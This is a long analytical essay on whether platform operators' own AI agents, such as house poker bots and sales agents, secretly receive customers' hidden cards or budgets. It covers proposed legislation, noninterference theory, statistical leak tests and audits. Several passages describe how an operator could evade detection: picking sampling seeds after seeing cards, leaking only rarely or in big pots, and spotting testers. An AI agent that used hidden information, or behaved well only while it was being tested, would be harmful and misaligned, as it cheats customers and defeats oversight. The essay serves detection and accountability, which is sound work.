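American legislators have started to write rules for AI agents on large platforms, but so far these address fair access rather than hidden information. A discussion draft in the U.S. Senate, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would let people appoint an AI agent to shop, post or manage accounts for them on any platform with more than 50 million monthly American customers. The platform would have to give such agents access on fair terms. If it had its own agent for the same job, it would have to offer competing agents a "functionally equivalent" interface. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from the office of Senator Warner, the draft's sponsor, the aim is to stop large platforms from favoring their own consumer agents.

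Equal access does not protect hidden information. Suppose a marketplace's shopping agent can look up each seller's reserve price. No clause in the bill forbids this. A competing agent could demand an equivalent interface, but it would probably fail, because the bill limits its access rights to those of a user, and users cannot see reserve prices. If the marketplace gave the reserve prices to every shopping agent, access would be equal, but sellers would be worse off than before.

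One clause in the bill lets an agent appointed by a user use that user's data only for the service the user has asked for. If a platform supplied agents to both sides of a sale, the buyer's agent could not pass the buyer's budget to the seller's agent. The clause covers only data that the agent received from the user or obtained on the user's behalf, so it would not stop the platform from finding the same budget in the buyer's search history. It would also not apply to a house agent that buys or bids for the operator itself, since the bill defines the agents it covers as acting on behalf of a user.

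### Rules that keep the operator out

Under section 13:69O-1.5(p) of the New Jersey Administrative Code, software for peer-to-peer table games such as online poker may not use "automated computerized patrons" (house bots) to compete with customers unless the state's gambling regulator authorises it. The rule does not list conditions for authorisation, so the regulator could in principle ask for evidence about what information a bot receives before approving it.

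The 2026 draft of GLI-19 bars an operator's employees, subcontractors, directors, owners and officers, and members of their households, from betting on any of the operator's games except through marked test accounts. It permits virtual opponents with disclosure. The draft does not explain the betting ban, but one obvious reason is that insiders may have information or access that customers lack. A house agent can have the same advantage, and the company may be able to give it hidden information much faster than a manager could use it.

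A ban on house bots means there should be none, so customers no longer need to know what one receives. They still have to trust that the operator is not secretly running accounts under other names. Such a ban would not have revealed any of the accounts that UltimateBet's cheats used. To reassure customers, an honest operator would have to show that it controls none of the players, which may be harder than showing what one declared bot receives.

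### Should operators have to stay out?

The strongest argument for a general ban is that an operator has much less reason to leak information if it cannot take part. An operator that competes behind an information barrier still earns more whenever the barrier fails, and it is also best placed to notice the failure. Under a ban, individual employees could still cheat, as insiders did at both poker sites, but the company's profits would no longer depend on the games it is supposed to police.

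In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect that large internet companies will by default control most of the AI agents people use, and that these "platform agents" will act in the companies' interests. They argue instead for "agent advocates", which users control and which act only for them. An agent advocate could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. They mainly propose public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms do not own, open technical standards, and competition rules that prevent platforms from shutting such agents out.

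The paper is mainly about agents that represent users, whereas a house agent is usually the user's counterparty. The two problems overlap in bargaining. In the restaurant example, the customer's secret was that the meal was worth $22 to them. If the customer's agent runs on the platform's servers, the platform could learn that figure and pass it to a service agent. An agent on the customer's own machine would send only its offers through the platform, so the figure would stay private unless the agent revealed it. Running agents locally would not keep hands private from the platform in an ordinary online poker game, because the server deals the cards and has access to every hand.

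Kapoor and colleagues also mention a narrower ban, under which regulators could prohibit large platforms from controlling agents that stand between users and particular services, perhaps in sensitive areas such as banking and healthcare. They present this as one of several possible additions to their own proposals and think that American regulation of platforms is unlikely. The draft AI AGENT Act, which came a year later, would implement something close to another of their suggestions, a requirement that platforms give users' agents access. It would not stop platforms from running agents.

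The most practical objection to a ban is that some new poker sites and exchanges need the operator to participate in order to get started. A ban could prevent some of them from opening, which would not help the customers it was meant to protect.

This objection is weaker once a market has grown, because an exchange with plenty of volume can attract outside firms. Operators can also pay for liquidity without trading themselves, for example through discounts and rebates like those alleged in the Kalshi lawsuits. Customers may dislike those payments too, but the payments do not give the exchange a trading position. Hiring an outside company to run the bots would achieve less if the operator still took a share of the bots' winnings, because the operator would still profit from a leak.

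A ban also removes a competitor. Consider a second-price auction in which each bidder's private value for an item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and every bidder bids its true value. With n bidders, the average highest value is 1,000 × n/(n + 1) and the average price is 1,000 × (n − 1)/(n + 1). With two customers and one honest house agent, the average highest value is $750 and the average price is $500. If a ban removes the house agent, these averages fall to about $667 and $333.

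In this example, the ban costs the seller about $167, and the two remaining customers gain about $83 each. The operator loses the $83 that its agent would have made on average, and no one's gain offsets that loss, because the item sometimes goes to a customer when the operator valued it more. The calculation assumes that the house agent sees nobody's bids. If it could see them and pushed up the price, as in the earlier commission example, the seller might still welcome the agent, and the winning bidder would pay the higher price.

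Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that platforms have more data, computing power and engineers, and that many users may find platform agents more convenient. They list other objections to their own proposal, including that developers do not yet know how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user, that a company that starts by building loyal agents may later change its strategy, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed. They answer that agents lie on a spectrum between platform control and user control, and that moving towards user control is worthwhile even if full user control is out of reach.

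A ban on operators competing on their own platforms makes most sense where independent participants are plentiful and a leak would be hard to detect, as in a busy dark pool, and least sense for a new poker site or prediction market that would otherwise be empty. New Jersey's approach, a ban with exceptions that the regulator must approve, can handle both cases. A regulator could also grant temporary approval that lapses once enough independent players or trading firms have arrived.

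## What exactly would have to be proved?

An operator that keeps playing on its own platform will want to tell customers that its house agent has "no privileged access". Nobody could test that promise, because it might mean that the agent could not obtain hidden information, did not receive any, or did not act on any. An operator would need different evidence for each meaning, and the rules in Ontario, GLI-19 and American securities law differ over what counts as a breach.

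### Access, receipt and use

Suppose a house agent plays poker on a machine that can query the site's card database. If the agent has permission to read other players' hole cards, it could obtain them, even if it never does. If a query returns an opponent's two kings and the result goes into the agent's prompt, the agent has received them. If it then folds a hand it would otherwise have called with, it has acted on them.

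If an agent could not obtain the cards, it did not receive them, and if it did not receive them, it did not act on them. The reverse does not hold, because an agent may have permission to see the cards and never use it, or may receive them when it was going to fold anyway. "Receive" also has to cover information derived from the cards. The rigged odds calculator never shows the agent an opponent's hand, but it returns 0.55 instead of 0.62 because of that hand, so the agent has still received hidden information.

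"Could not obtain" is the hardest claim to support, because the operator has to account for every path through its systems, including paths nobody has used and permissions that an administrator could grant tomorrow. "Did not act on" is closest to what customers care about, since a leak costs them money only when it changes a bet. But it is harder to show than "did not receive", which concerns a definite list of inputs that somebody can record and check.

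Some security tools for AI agents already track what an agent has received, whether or not the model used it. *FIDES*, a system described in *SPA* (2026), attaches a secrecy label to each piece of information and labels the agent's current context by combining the labels of everything it has read. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for AI agents that tracks labels in a similar way and aims to guarantee that a result with a given label depends only on inputs at that level or below.

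### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives a precise form of this guarantee, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. A user can be a program, so the definition can apply to the platform's own agents.

Their test works by deletion. Let w be the list of all the commands that users have given the system, in order, and let w′ be the same list with one group's commands removed. The group does not interfere with a user u if, for every possible list w,

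out(w, u) = out(w′, u),

where out(w, u) is what u sees after the commands in w.

In a sealed-bid auction, the group would be the customers and the commands would be their bids. Suppose one customer bids $740, another bids $700, and the house agent then looks at its screen. The screen should be exactly the same as if neither bid had been made. If it shows "2 bids received", the auction fails the test, even though no price has leaked. The operator can hide the count or declare that every bidder may see it. The requirement also has to end at the deadline, because the announcement of the winner is supposed to depend on the bids. Security researchers call such a planned release declassification, and *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) shows how to write rules that allow it.

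The 1982 definition assumes a system that always responds to the same commands in the same way. A language model that picks its actions partly by chance may call in one run and fold in the next with nothing changed, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Let x stand for the agent's declared inputs, s and s′ for two possible values of the hidden information, and a for an action. The agent satisfies probabilistic noninterference if

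P(a | x, s) = P(a | x, s′)

for every action, every set of declared inputs, and every pair of secrets that could occur with those inputs. For someone who already knows the declared inputs, learning the secret would then be no help in predicting the action. Statisticians call this conditional independence. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) gives an early definition by Gray in the same form, with the condition applied to each new output as the system runs.

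*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) proves that noninterference is equivalent to the absence of a causal effect, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it. The relevant experiment is to change the opponent's cards, keep everything the agent is allowed to see the same, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### A game with one hidden card

The smallest useful example has one rival, whose card is High or Low with equal probability. The rival has not acted yet, so the house agent has no legitimate clue about the card. The agent must call or fold. Compared with folding, calling gains $10 against Low and loses $10 against High.

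An honest agent calls 60% of the time whichever card the rival holds. A leaking agent, which is shown the rival's card, calls 20% of the time against High and 100% of the time against Low.

| Agent | Calls against High | Calls against Low | Calls overall | Average gain per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 60% | 60% | $0 |
| Leaking | 20% | 100% | 60% | $4 |

The leaking agent's overall rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 100% = 60%, the same as the honest agent's. A customer who counted only calls and folds would see no difference, but there is a very large difference once the decisions are sorted by the hidden card.

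A single decision cannot prove a leak, even when the card is known, because the honest agent sometimes calls and sometimes folds against each card. It calls against Low 60% of the time, so an observer who starts out thinking the two agents are equally likely should put the chance of a leak at 62.5% after seeing that call (1.0 ÷ 1.6). A fold against High would instead put it at about 67%.

A single decision cannot clear the agent either. The leaking agent in the table never folds against Low, so one fold against Low would rule it out. But a more careful cheat could call 25% of the time against High and 95% against Low, which also averages 60%, and that fold would not rule it out.

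It is not enough to show that each action is possible with either card. The careful cheat passes that test, since it sometimes calls and sometimes folds with either one. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system with the same weakness. It may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. But a version that always outputs the secret bit meets that specification and reveals the secret every time.

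### Why a log of one hand is not enough

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs a hyperproperty. Noninterference is one, because whether a run is acceptable depends on what the system does in other runs. Checking single decisions therefore shows little about whether it holds. By contrast, a rule that every request must match the requester's permissions applies to each run separately, so one log entry that breaks it proves a violation.

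If a log shows that a message to the house agent contained an opponent's cards, that proves the agent received hidden information. A leak through the calculator's answer of 0.55 is harder to prove, because nothing in the log entry itself is improper. The leak shows up only when you compare that answer with the one the calculator would have given if the opponent had held different cards.

If the system is deterministic, two runs can be enough to expose a leak. The tester keeps the agent's permitted inputs the same, changes the opponent's cards and checks whether the agent's action changes. *Hypercontracts* (2021) notes that no single run could refute noninterference. If the actions match, however, the test has ruled out a difference only between those two hands. A poker player with two hole cards faces 1,225 possible hands from one opponent before the shared cards appear, and that count covers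 only one starting position.

When the agent acts partly by chance, the tester has to repeat the same inputs many times and count the results, as the textbook *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) describes. The number of repetitions depends on the size of the leak. The test also needs a tolerance, since no finite count can show that two probabilities are exactly equal. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a control system for AI agents that use tools, allows a small margin in its requirement that no observer be able to tell apart two situations that differ only in a secret. It uses this requirement as a yardstick and does not claim that its own system meets it.

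Even a small margin can be worth money. An agent in the toy game that called 59% of the time against High and 61% against Low would gain an average of 10 cents a hand, or $100,000 over a million hands. Customers would want to know what tolerance the operator chose and how many hands its agent played.

Mathematical proof can sometimes replace this testing. Clarkson and Schneider describe a method that pairs a program with a copy of itself. The two start with the same public data but may have different secrets, and the prover has to show that they always finish with the same public data. This is realistic for a short script that assembles a house agent's prompt. It is much harder for a language model, but the operator may not need a proof about the model. If the prompt and every other input carry no hidden information, the model's action cannot carry any either, however complicated the model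 is. An operator therefore has a strong reason to prove that its agent did not receive the cards, rather than try to prove how the model uses its inputs.

### The declared inputs need their own test

The formula above has a gap because it doesn't check whether the declared inputs themselves contain hidden information. If the operator declared a prompt that included the line "seat three has two kings", the formula would still hold, because the cards would affect the agent's action only through the prompt.

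The sampling seed leaves the same gap, because the operator can choose it after seeing the cards. Suppose the honest agent in the toy game has ten possible seeds, and seeds 1 to 6 make it call while 7 to 10 make it fold. If the operator picks a seed at random, the agent calls 60% of the time. A dishonest operator could always pick from seeds 1 to 6 against Low, but do so only 20% of the time against High. The agent would then call 100% of the time against Low and 20% against High, exactly like the leaking agent.

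Each of these decisions would look correct when checked against the declared inputs. With seed 3, for example, the agent calls whatever the rival holds. The leak shows only in the choice of seeds, because seeds 7 to 10 never appear when the rival holds Low.

The operator therefore has two things to prove. One is that the agent's action depends on nothing except the declared inputs. The other is that the declared inputs carry no more about the secrets than a customer in the same seat would know. If v is that customer's view of the game, this second requirement is

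P(x | v, s) = P(x | v, s′).

Together the two equations guarantee that the agent plays as if it had only the customer's view. v has to include the form and timing of the information as well as its content, as Pipeline's orange lights showed.

### What the agent may work out for itself

Good players learn about hidden cards from what happens at the table, and a fair test has to allow this. Suppose the rival in the toy game now acts first, and bets 90% of the time with High and 30% of the time with Low. After a bet, the chance that the rival holds High is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. The house agent is entitled to use that figure, as is anyone else who knows how the rival plays.

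An honest agent that responds to its rival's betting will play differently against the two cards. If it stays in the hand half the time after a bet and always after a check (when staying in requires no further bet), it stays in 55% of the time against High and 85% against Low. A customer who compared only those two figures might suspect a leak, but after a bet the agent stays in 50% of the time whichever card the rival holds. A fair comparison includes only hands in which the agent saw the same things.

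Cryptographers have a similar problem when several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The result reveals something about those inputs, so strict noninterference is impossible. *Language-Based Security for Low-Level MPC* (2024) uses a weaker requirement, under which dishonest participants have no better chance of guessing the others' secrets than the result and their own inputs already give them. Similarly, the house agent at the poker table may be 75% sure of the rival's card after a bet, but not 100%.

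Some of an agent's knowledge about other players' hands does not come from their behaviour. An agent that holds the king of spades knows that nobody else does, because all the cards come from one deck, and no information has passed from the opponents to the agent. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* similarly distinguishes sharing information from a flow of information.

It is less clear how to treat the operator's records of past play. Customers can take notes on opponents at their own tables, but only the operator can store every bet at every table, even though each bet was visible to somebody. An operator that gives its house agent such a record should declare it, as Pipeline should have done with its affiliate's database of lights. Training the agent on records that include unrevealed cards is a more serious problem.

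### Where the secrets are

Hidden information may sit in several places at once, and an operator that protects only its game server may miss some of them.

| Place | Hidden information it may hold | A possible path to the house agent |
|---|---|---|
| Game or auction server | every hand, undealt cards, sealed bids | a shared database |
| Third-party agents that the operator hosts | cards and budgets in prompts, strategy notes in memory | the hosting service's logs |
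| The model provider's logs | the prompts that customers' agents send | a provider that also runs or supplies the house agent |
| Staff | whatever their support tools display | a change to the house agent's instructions |

Hosted agents are easy to overlook because they seem to belong to somebody else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an organisation loses sole control of the system when it deploys an agent in an environment shared with others. If a customer's poker agent runs on the operator's machines, the operator can reach everything the agent holds. That includes the hole cards in its prompt and any plan in its memory to bluff on the next round, even if the card server is perfectly sealed.

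Many agents send each prompt to a model provider, a company that runs the language model on its own computers and may keep logs. If the operator is also a model provider, it may receive the cards of customers whose agents run elsewhere but use its model. If the operator and its customers use the same outside provider, the prompts of all the players at a table may end up in that company's records.

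Staff can carry information between systems that have no technical connection, as Pipeline's head of help desk did by telephone. Goguen and Meseguer designed their method to cover systems with manual parts, so an operator can treat its employees as users too. The operator would then have to show that no action during a hand by anyone who can see the cards changes what the house agent receives.

### Stating the boundary

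A claim that the house agent receives no hidden information means little until the operator says what counts as part of the agent. In the earlier example, a poker server sends complete records of the table to the agent's machine, where a script deletes the opponents' cards. If the agent is only the language model, it receives no hidden information as long as the script works, but if the agent includes the whole machine, it has received the opponents' cards since the first hand. An operator could truthfully say that the model receives no hidden information and let customers assume the same of the whole machine. The operator's definition can also leave out a person who sees the hidden cards, as one limited to the betting account at Absolute Poker might have done.

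Goguen and Meseguer said their definition was not meant to cover information that users get outside the system, or unauthorised facts that users infer from authorised ones. They also set out four steps for securing a system: find out what its users need, write that down as a formal requirement, build a model of the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. Only the proof is purely mathematical. If the model leaves out the help desk, a correct proof does not rule out a leak through a telephone call to it.

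A testable claim for a poker site might therefore be that, from the deal until the end of the hand, the house agent's weights, prompt, tool results, memory and seed depend on other players' cards and on undealt cards only through what a customer in the same seat would see. The boundary includes the card server, the machines that run the house agent, the service that hosts customers' agents, and all employees who can read or change any of these. It excludes customers' own computers and outside model providers.

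Customers could dispute the details of such a claim, but they would know what it leaves out. For example, a customer whose agent sends its cards to an outside provider would have to ask that provider who can read its logs and whether the platform's operator is also a client.

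## Can participants detect a leak from the agent's behaviour?

Customers cannot inspect the card server or read the house agent's prompt, but they can record what the agent does. Players caught cheats at Absolute Poker and UltimateBet that way, but those cheats won greedily. A careful operator would win less, so customers need a test that can detect a small advantage.

### Win rates

Most players would first look at how much the agent wins. The usual measure is big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100), where the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes. A player who wins 5 bb/100 at a table with a $2 big blind makes $10 every 100 hands on average.

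Luck makes this measure very noisy. PokerGods' *Poker Variance Calculator*, from a site that earns commission on gambling links, gives a typical standard deviation of 80 to 120 bb/100 for no-limit hold'em. Better data support that range. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder simulated contests between the best and worst 1% of players from a large online database in *Beyond Chance?* (2015). The better group won 21.2 bb/100 more on average but was behind after 10,000 hands 4% of the time, which implies a standard deviation of about 85 for each player. *SpinGPT* (2025) reports that a language model beat an older poker program by 13.4 bb/100 over 30,000 hands, with a 95% margin of error of 12.9. That implies a standard deviation of about 114, so 100 is a reasonable round figure.

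If the standard deviation is 100 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), the average result over n hands has a standard error of 1,000/√n bb/100, which is the typical gap between the measured average and the true one. After 10,000 hands, the standard error is 10 bb/100.

Suppose that a fair agent would break even. A customer who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm should suspect the agent only if its result is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To catch a real edge of d bb/100 in 80% of cases, the customer needs d to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The edge must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives

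n = (2,800 / d)².

| Agent's edge | Hands needed if the standard deviation is 85 | If it is 100 | If it is 114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bb/100 | 2,300 | 3,100 | 4,100 |
| 20 bb/100 | 14,200 | 19,600 | 25,500 |
| 5 bb/100 | 227,000 | 314,000 | 408,000 |

Potter van Loon and colleagues put the speed of online play at 60 to 80 hands an hour, so 314,000 hands would take one person at one table roughly 4,000 to 5,000 hours. The average player in their database played 746 hands in a year at the stakes they studied. Customers would have to pool their results to detect an edge of 5 bb/100.

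Card Player's *Variance* objects to such calculations because poker results are not normally distributed and a player's win rate depends on how many weak opponents are at the table. The shape of the distribution matters little over thousands of hands, since averages become close to normal, as Potter van Loon and colleagues found in their simulations. Weak opponents are a much bigger problem because they undermine the assumption that a fair agent would break even.

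An honest agent can win by a large margin just by playing well. According to *DeepStack* (2017), the poker program of that name beat 33 professionals by an average of about 49 bb/100 over 44,852 hands, which is almost the same as the edge of 50 in the table.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong professionals win around 5 bb/100. In its tests, 14 language models each played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates a strategy no opponent can beat on average. After an adjustment for luck, the best model lost 16 bb/100 and the worst lost 190. Owners of these models who used the formula above would probably accuse an honest opponent of cheating, after about 220 hands with the worst model and 31,000 with the best.

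Newer models may lose less. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 28 language models at two-player hold'em and ranks GPT-6 Astra first, but its ratings do not show how close the models come to a program like GTO Wizard AI. Strong honest agents may also be getting easier to build. *PokerSkill* (2026) claims that a language model can play at expert level using written poker rules, with no special training.

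To interpret a win rate, a customer would have to know how much the same agent would win against the same opponents without access to hidden information. Only the operator could run that experiment. An operator could also give a mediocre agent just enough hidden information to play like a good professional, and its results would look unremarkable.

One method for removing much of the luck from poker results would make a poor leak detector. *AIVAT* (2016) reports that the method cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands. It does this by averaging a result over all the hidden cards a player could have had. As *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) explains, this relies on the player's opponents acting the same way whatever those cards were, which is no longer true if an opponent sees the cards and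 acts on them.

A house agent that sees the cards breaks that assumption. Suppose a customer bluffs and the agent calls. The method would average the result of that call over every hand the customer might have bet, many of them strong, so the customer would appear to have been unlucky. It would count part of the profit from the leak as luck and remove it.

### Randomised secrets

A better test checks directly for noninterference, regardless of who wins. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* explains how to do this when the tester cannot see inside the system. The tester assigns the secrets at random, as researchers assign treatments in a drug trial.

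Suppose a marketplace operator's sales agent offers a meal for $18, and customers can register a private maximum price that sellers are not supposed to see. To test for a leak, a customer shuffles a list with equal numbers of $15s and $22s and registers the next figure as their maximum before each session. They send the agent the same opening message every time and record whether it offers a discount. A leaking agent would tend to discount when the maximum is $15, to save the sale, and hold its price when the maximum is $22. An honest agent would discount equally often in both groups, apart from chance.

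Skill does not affect this comparison because the list is random, so the maximum price has no connection with the time of day, the restaurant's stock or anything the agent remembers about the customer. Even a very skilled sales agent could not work it out from the opening message.

If the agent discounts with probability p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, each group needs about

m = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

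sessions, for the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection as before (7.84 is 2.8 squared). Rates of 55% and 65% need about 370 sessions per group. Rates of 59.5% and 60.5% need about 37,600, because a difference one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many sessions.

The formula also applies to call rates in poker. In the toy game with one hidden card, an agent that called 55% of the time against High and 65% against Low would gain 50 cents a hand. A customer could detect this in about 740 hands by comparing call rates, but would need about 1,900 by tracking only winnings, even though a fair agent in that game breaks even exactly.

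A test that finds no difference between the groups does not prove that the agent cannot see hidden information. If two groups of 370 sessions each show a rate of 60%, the true rates could still differ by up to about 7 percentage points. With 37,600 sessions in each group, this margin falls to about 0.7 points.

For small experiments, *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* recommends a permutation test, which requires no knowledge of how the agent works. Suppose a customer runs eight sessions, four with each maximum, and the agent offers a discount in all four $15 sessions and none of the $22 ones. If the secret had no effect, the agent would have given the same eight responses whichever four sessions got the $15 maximum. There are 70 ways to choose those four sessions. One produces this split and another produces its reverse, so the chance of a split this clean without any effect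 is 2 in 70, or about 3%.

The sessions also have to be comparable. If the customer ran every $15 session on a Monday, a weekly promotion could look like a leak. An earlier session can influence a later one through the agent's memory, so it is safer to stop each session after the agent's first offer or to use separate accounts.

The secret must be stored somewhere it could leak from. If the customer keeps the maximum price only on a laptop, the customer learns nothing about the operator's servers from the experiment. Investigators sometimes use a "barium meal", giving each suspect a slightly different version of a document and waiting to see which version reaches the newspapers. A customer could similarly register a maximum of $15 with the platform, put $22 in the memory of a hosted shopping agent, and swap the two at random. If the sales agent's discounts followed the figure stored in one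 of those places, the customer would know which copy was leaking.

In poker, the shuffle randomises the customer's cards. The house agent's first decision, before the customer has acted, is the natural one to examine, but this test has a small flaw because both hands come from the same deck. If the customer holds two aces, the chance that the house agent holds at least one ace is about 8%, compared with 16% if the customer holds none. An honest agent will therefore raise slightly less often against aces. A decoy avoids this problem. For example, a customer could plant a note saying "bluff at every chance tonight" in a file that their hosted agent never opens. If the house agent called more often on the nights when the file contained the note, it would be responding to something it should not have seen.

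### When the customer's own behaviour reveals the secret

The randomised test gives the clearest result before the secret has influenced anything the customer does in public. After that, an honest agent can infer something about the secret from that behaviour, as it did from the rival's bet in the toy game. In shopping, a customer's agent may reveal a useful clue in its opening sentence.

*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) measured how much such conversations reveal. In a simulated shop, an AI agent bought wireless headphones for a customer it knew only from a short description, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive stereo. The researchers had assigned each of six descriptions a maximum price between $50 and $500, which the agent never saw. The agent exchanged up to four rounds of messages with an AI sales agent, and another AI then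 read the transcript and estimated the customer's maximum.

Across 360 conversations, the estimates rose by an average of $1.00 for every $1.00 increase in the assigned price, and the average error was $48. The researchers then deleted every mention of the customer's job, possessions, lifestyle and finances from the transcripts. The estimates still rose by $0.93 per dollar, because the way the agent shopped also hinted at the assigned price. An agent buying for the student hesitated over a $40 price difference, while one buying for the audiophile asked technical questions and did not object to a $400 price.

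In another 360 conversations, the buying agent had an exact dollar budget and instructions to keep it confidential. The estimates rose by only $0.21 for each additional dollar of budget, so the agent revealed much less than when it acted out a description of a person.

All the agents in the experiment were copies of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the customers were invented, and the sales agent was not told to exploit what it learned. The experiment shows that a conversation can contain this information but not that sellers use it. This is still a serious problem for anyone trying to prove a leak, because a sales agent that quoted higher prices to the audiophile might have relied only on what the customer said, and the operator could truthfully say so.

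The customer can avoid this confusion by randomising something that their own agent does not know. In the meal example, the shopping agent would never see the registered maximum, so if the sales agent's prices still followed that figure, the conversation could not explain why. However, a decoy tests only the place where the customer puts it. An operator that ignored the registered maximum but read the shopping agent's prompt would pass the test.

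### Allowing for what the agent could see

Decoys do not work for real hole cards, because customers have to bet according to their cards. Customers instead have to compare hands with the same public history and check whether the agent's actions still vary with the customer's cards. This tests conditional independence, the property that defined noninterference for an agent that acts partly by chance.

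The test is simple when there are only a few possible histories. In the toy game, the rival either bets or checks, so a customer can run one comparison on the hands with a bet and another on the hands with a check. A real no-limit hand can have bets of many sizes over several rounds, and a negotiation has free text. After a few exchanges, hardly any two histories are the same, so the customer has almost no matching cases to compare.

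Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that this difficulty has no general solution when the history can vary continuously. If a test accuses honest agents at most 5% of the time, whatever their strategies and whatever the customers do, it also catches any given leaking agent at most 5% of the time. This is no better than ignoring the data and accusing one agent in 20 at random.

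The reason is that the agent's behaviour always has a possible honest explanation. Suppose a customer's bets vary by a few cents, and the agent folds to $47.13 and calls $47.21. It may have seen the cards, or it may have noticed that this customer's bets end in certain digits when the customer has a strong hand. If no bet ever repeats exactly, no amount of data can rule out every explanation of that kind. Strictly, the theorem does not cover poker bets, because they come in whole cents, but there are so many possible histories that customers face almost the same problem.

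Customers can still run useful tests if they make some assumptions. Shah and Peters note that the problem becomes testable if one of the two relationships is already known, such as how the secret depends on the history. A customer whose poker program follows fixed probabilities knows this relationship. Suppose the program plays like the rival in the toy game, which held High in 75% of the hands in which it bet. If the house agent calls 200 of those bets without seeing the card, the program should have held High in about 150 of them, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 130 would be strong evidence of a leak.

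This approach suits simple programs best. A person does not know the exact probabilities behind their own bets. The owner of a language-model agent would have to run the model many times for each decision to find out how likely it was to make the same bet with each of the other hands it could have held.

Shah and Peters propose another method for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. One statistical model predicts the house agent's action from the public history, and another predicts the customer's secret from the same history. For each hand, the customer multiplies the two prediction errors, then averages the products across hands. If the agent calls more often than predicted in the hands where the customer's cards are weaker than predicted, the average moves away from zero.

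The method is reliable only if both predictions become accurate quickly enough as data accumulates. Shah and Peters consider this a mild requirement, but someone has to judge whether it holds for a particular game. An operator could dispute that judgement by claiming that its agent had noticed a betting pattern that the customer's model missed. The method can also miss a leak that makes the agent call too often in some situations and too rarely in others, because the errors may cancel out.

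### Operators that cheat rarely or selectively

An operator can defeat most of these tests by leaking less often. In the toy game, a customer could detect the leaking agent within a few dozen hands because its two call rates were 80 percentage points apart. If the operator showed the agent the customer's card in only one hand in 100, the gap would shrink to 0.8 percentage points, and the customer would need about 59,000 hands with each card to detect the leak. The agent would still gain an average of 4 cents a hand, or $40,000 over a million hands.

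A sensible cheat would use hidden information in the largest pots rather than in random hands, because one correct fold there can be worth more than a hundred small ones. Customers should therefore analyse large pots separately. The sample is smaller, but honest hands from small pots no longer dilute the difference. Some customers also have to play at high stakes, because an experiment at a low-stakes table would not reveal a leak that the operator uses only at higher stakes.

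The operator might also try to identify the customers who are testing. An account that sends the same opening message 740 times and never buys a meal is easy to spot. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* proves that no experiment from outside can establish with certainty that a system has no leak, because an agent that behaves well during the test might behave differently with the next customer. The paper also proves that no such experiment can establish with certainty that a system has a leak, since any pattern could be a coincidence, but in that case statistics can make coincidence a very unlikely explanation.

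The best defence against an operator who hides a leak during tests is to make testing look like ordinary use. This is easier in poker because every customer already receives random cards. Customers can save records of their own hands and decide a year later whether to analyse them, so the operator would have to guess in advance who will do so. The records need to include folded hands, because the house agent's own decision to call often determines which hands reach a showdown.

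On a marketplace, many customers could each randomise their registered maximum in some of their ordinary purchases and combine the results. Distinguishing a rate of 59.5% from one of 60.5% would take 1,000 customers about 75 purchases each. They would need to trust whoever collected the records, since a competitor of the platform could submit invented records.

Large numbers of testers also produce false alarms. If 1,000 customers separately tested an honest agent at the 5% level, about 50 of them would wrongly conclude that it leaked, and some would probably publish that result. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but needs more data. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the test to distinguish rates of 55% and 65% needs about 810 observations per group instead of 370.

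Even a convincing positive result shows only that the secret influenced the agent somehow. The leak could come from the operator's database or from an outside model provider that serves both sides. Customers can narrow down the source by planting decoys in different places, but finding the path would take access to the operator's systems, as it did at UltimateBet.

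## What can an auditor inside the company establish?

An auditor with access to the operator's systems can read the code, logs and permissions to look directly for a path that leaks hidden information to the operator's agents. But customers then have to trust the auditor, whom the operator often pays, and much of what the auditor reads comes from the operator's own records.

### Tracing the cards

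On a poker site, the auditor would start by finding every copy of the hole cards. Besides the live database, there may be a backup, a copy for the team that investigates fraud, an error log that saves whole messages when a program crashes, and the prompts of any customers' agents that the site hosts. An audit of the live database alone would miss a house agent that reads the fraud team's copy.

For each copy, the auditor lists the people and programs that can read it. Indirect permissions are easy to miss. The house agent's account may not have permission to read the cards itself but may belong to a group, such as "game services", that does. It may also be able to use another program that has permission, as ITG's trading desk did when it connected to a tool meant for support staff.

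The auditor can check the permissions to see which accounts could read the cards, and the query log to see which ones did. Most databases can record each request with its time and the account that made it. A site that deals 100,000 hands a day will have too many entries to read individually, but the auditor can write a script that lists each time an account other than the dealing program's read a hand's cards between the deal and the last bet. On an honest site this list should be very short, and the operator should be able to explain each entry. The log identifies only accounts, so if many employees share one login, as the SEC alleged happened at Virtu, the auditor cannot tell who made the request.

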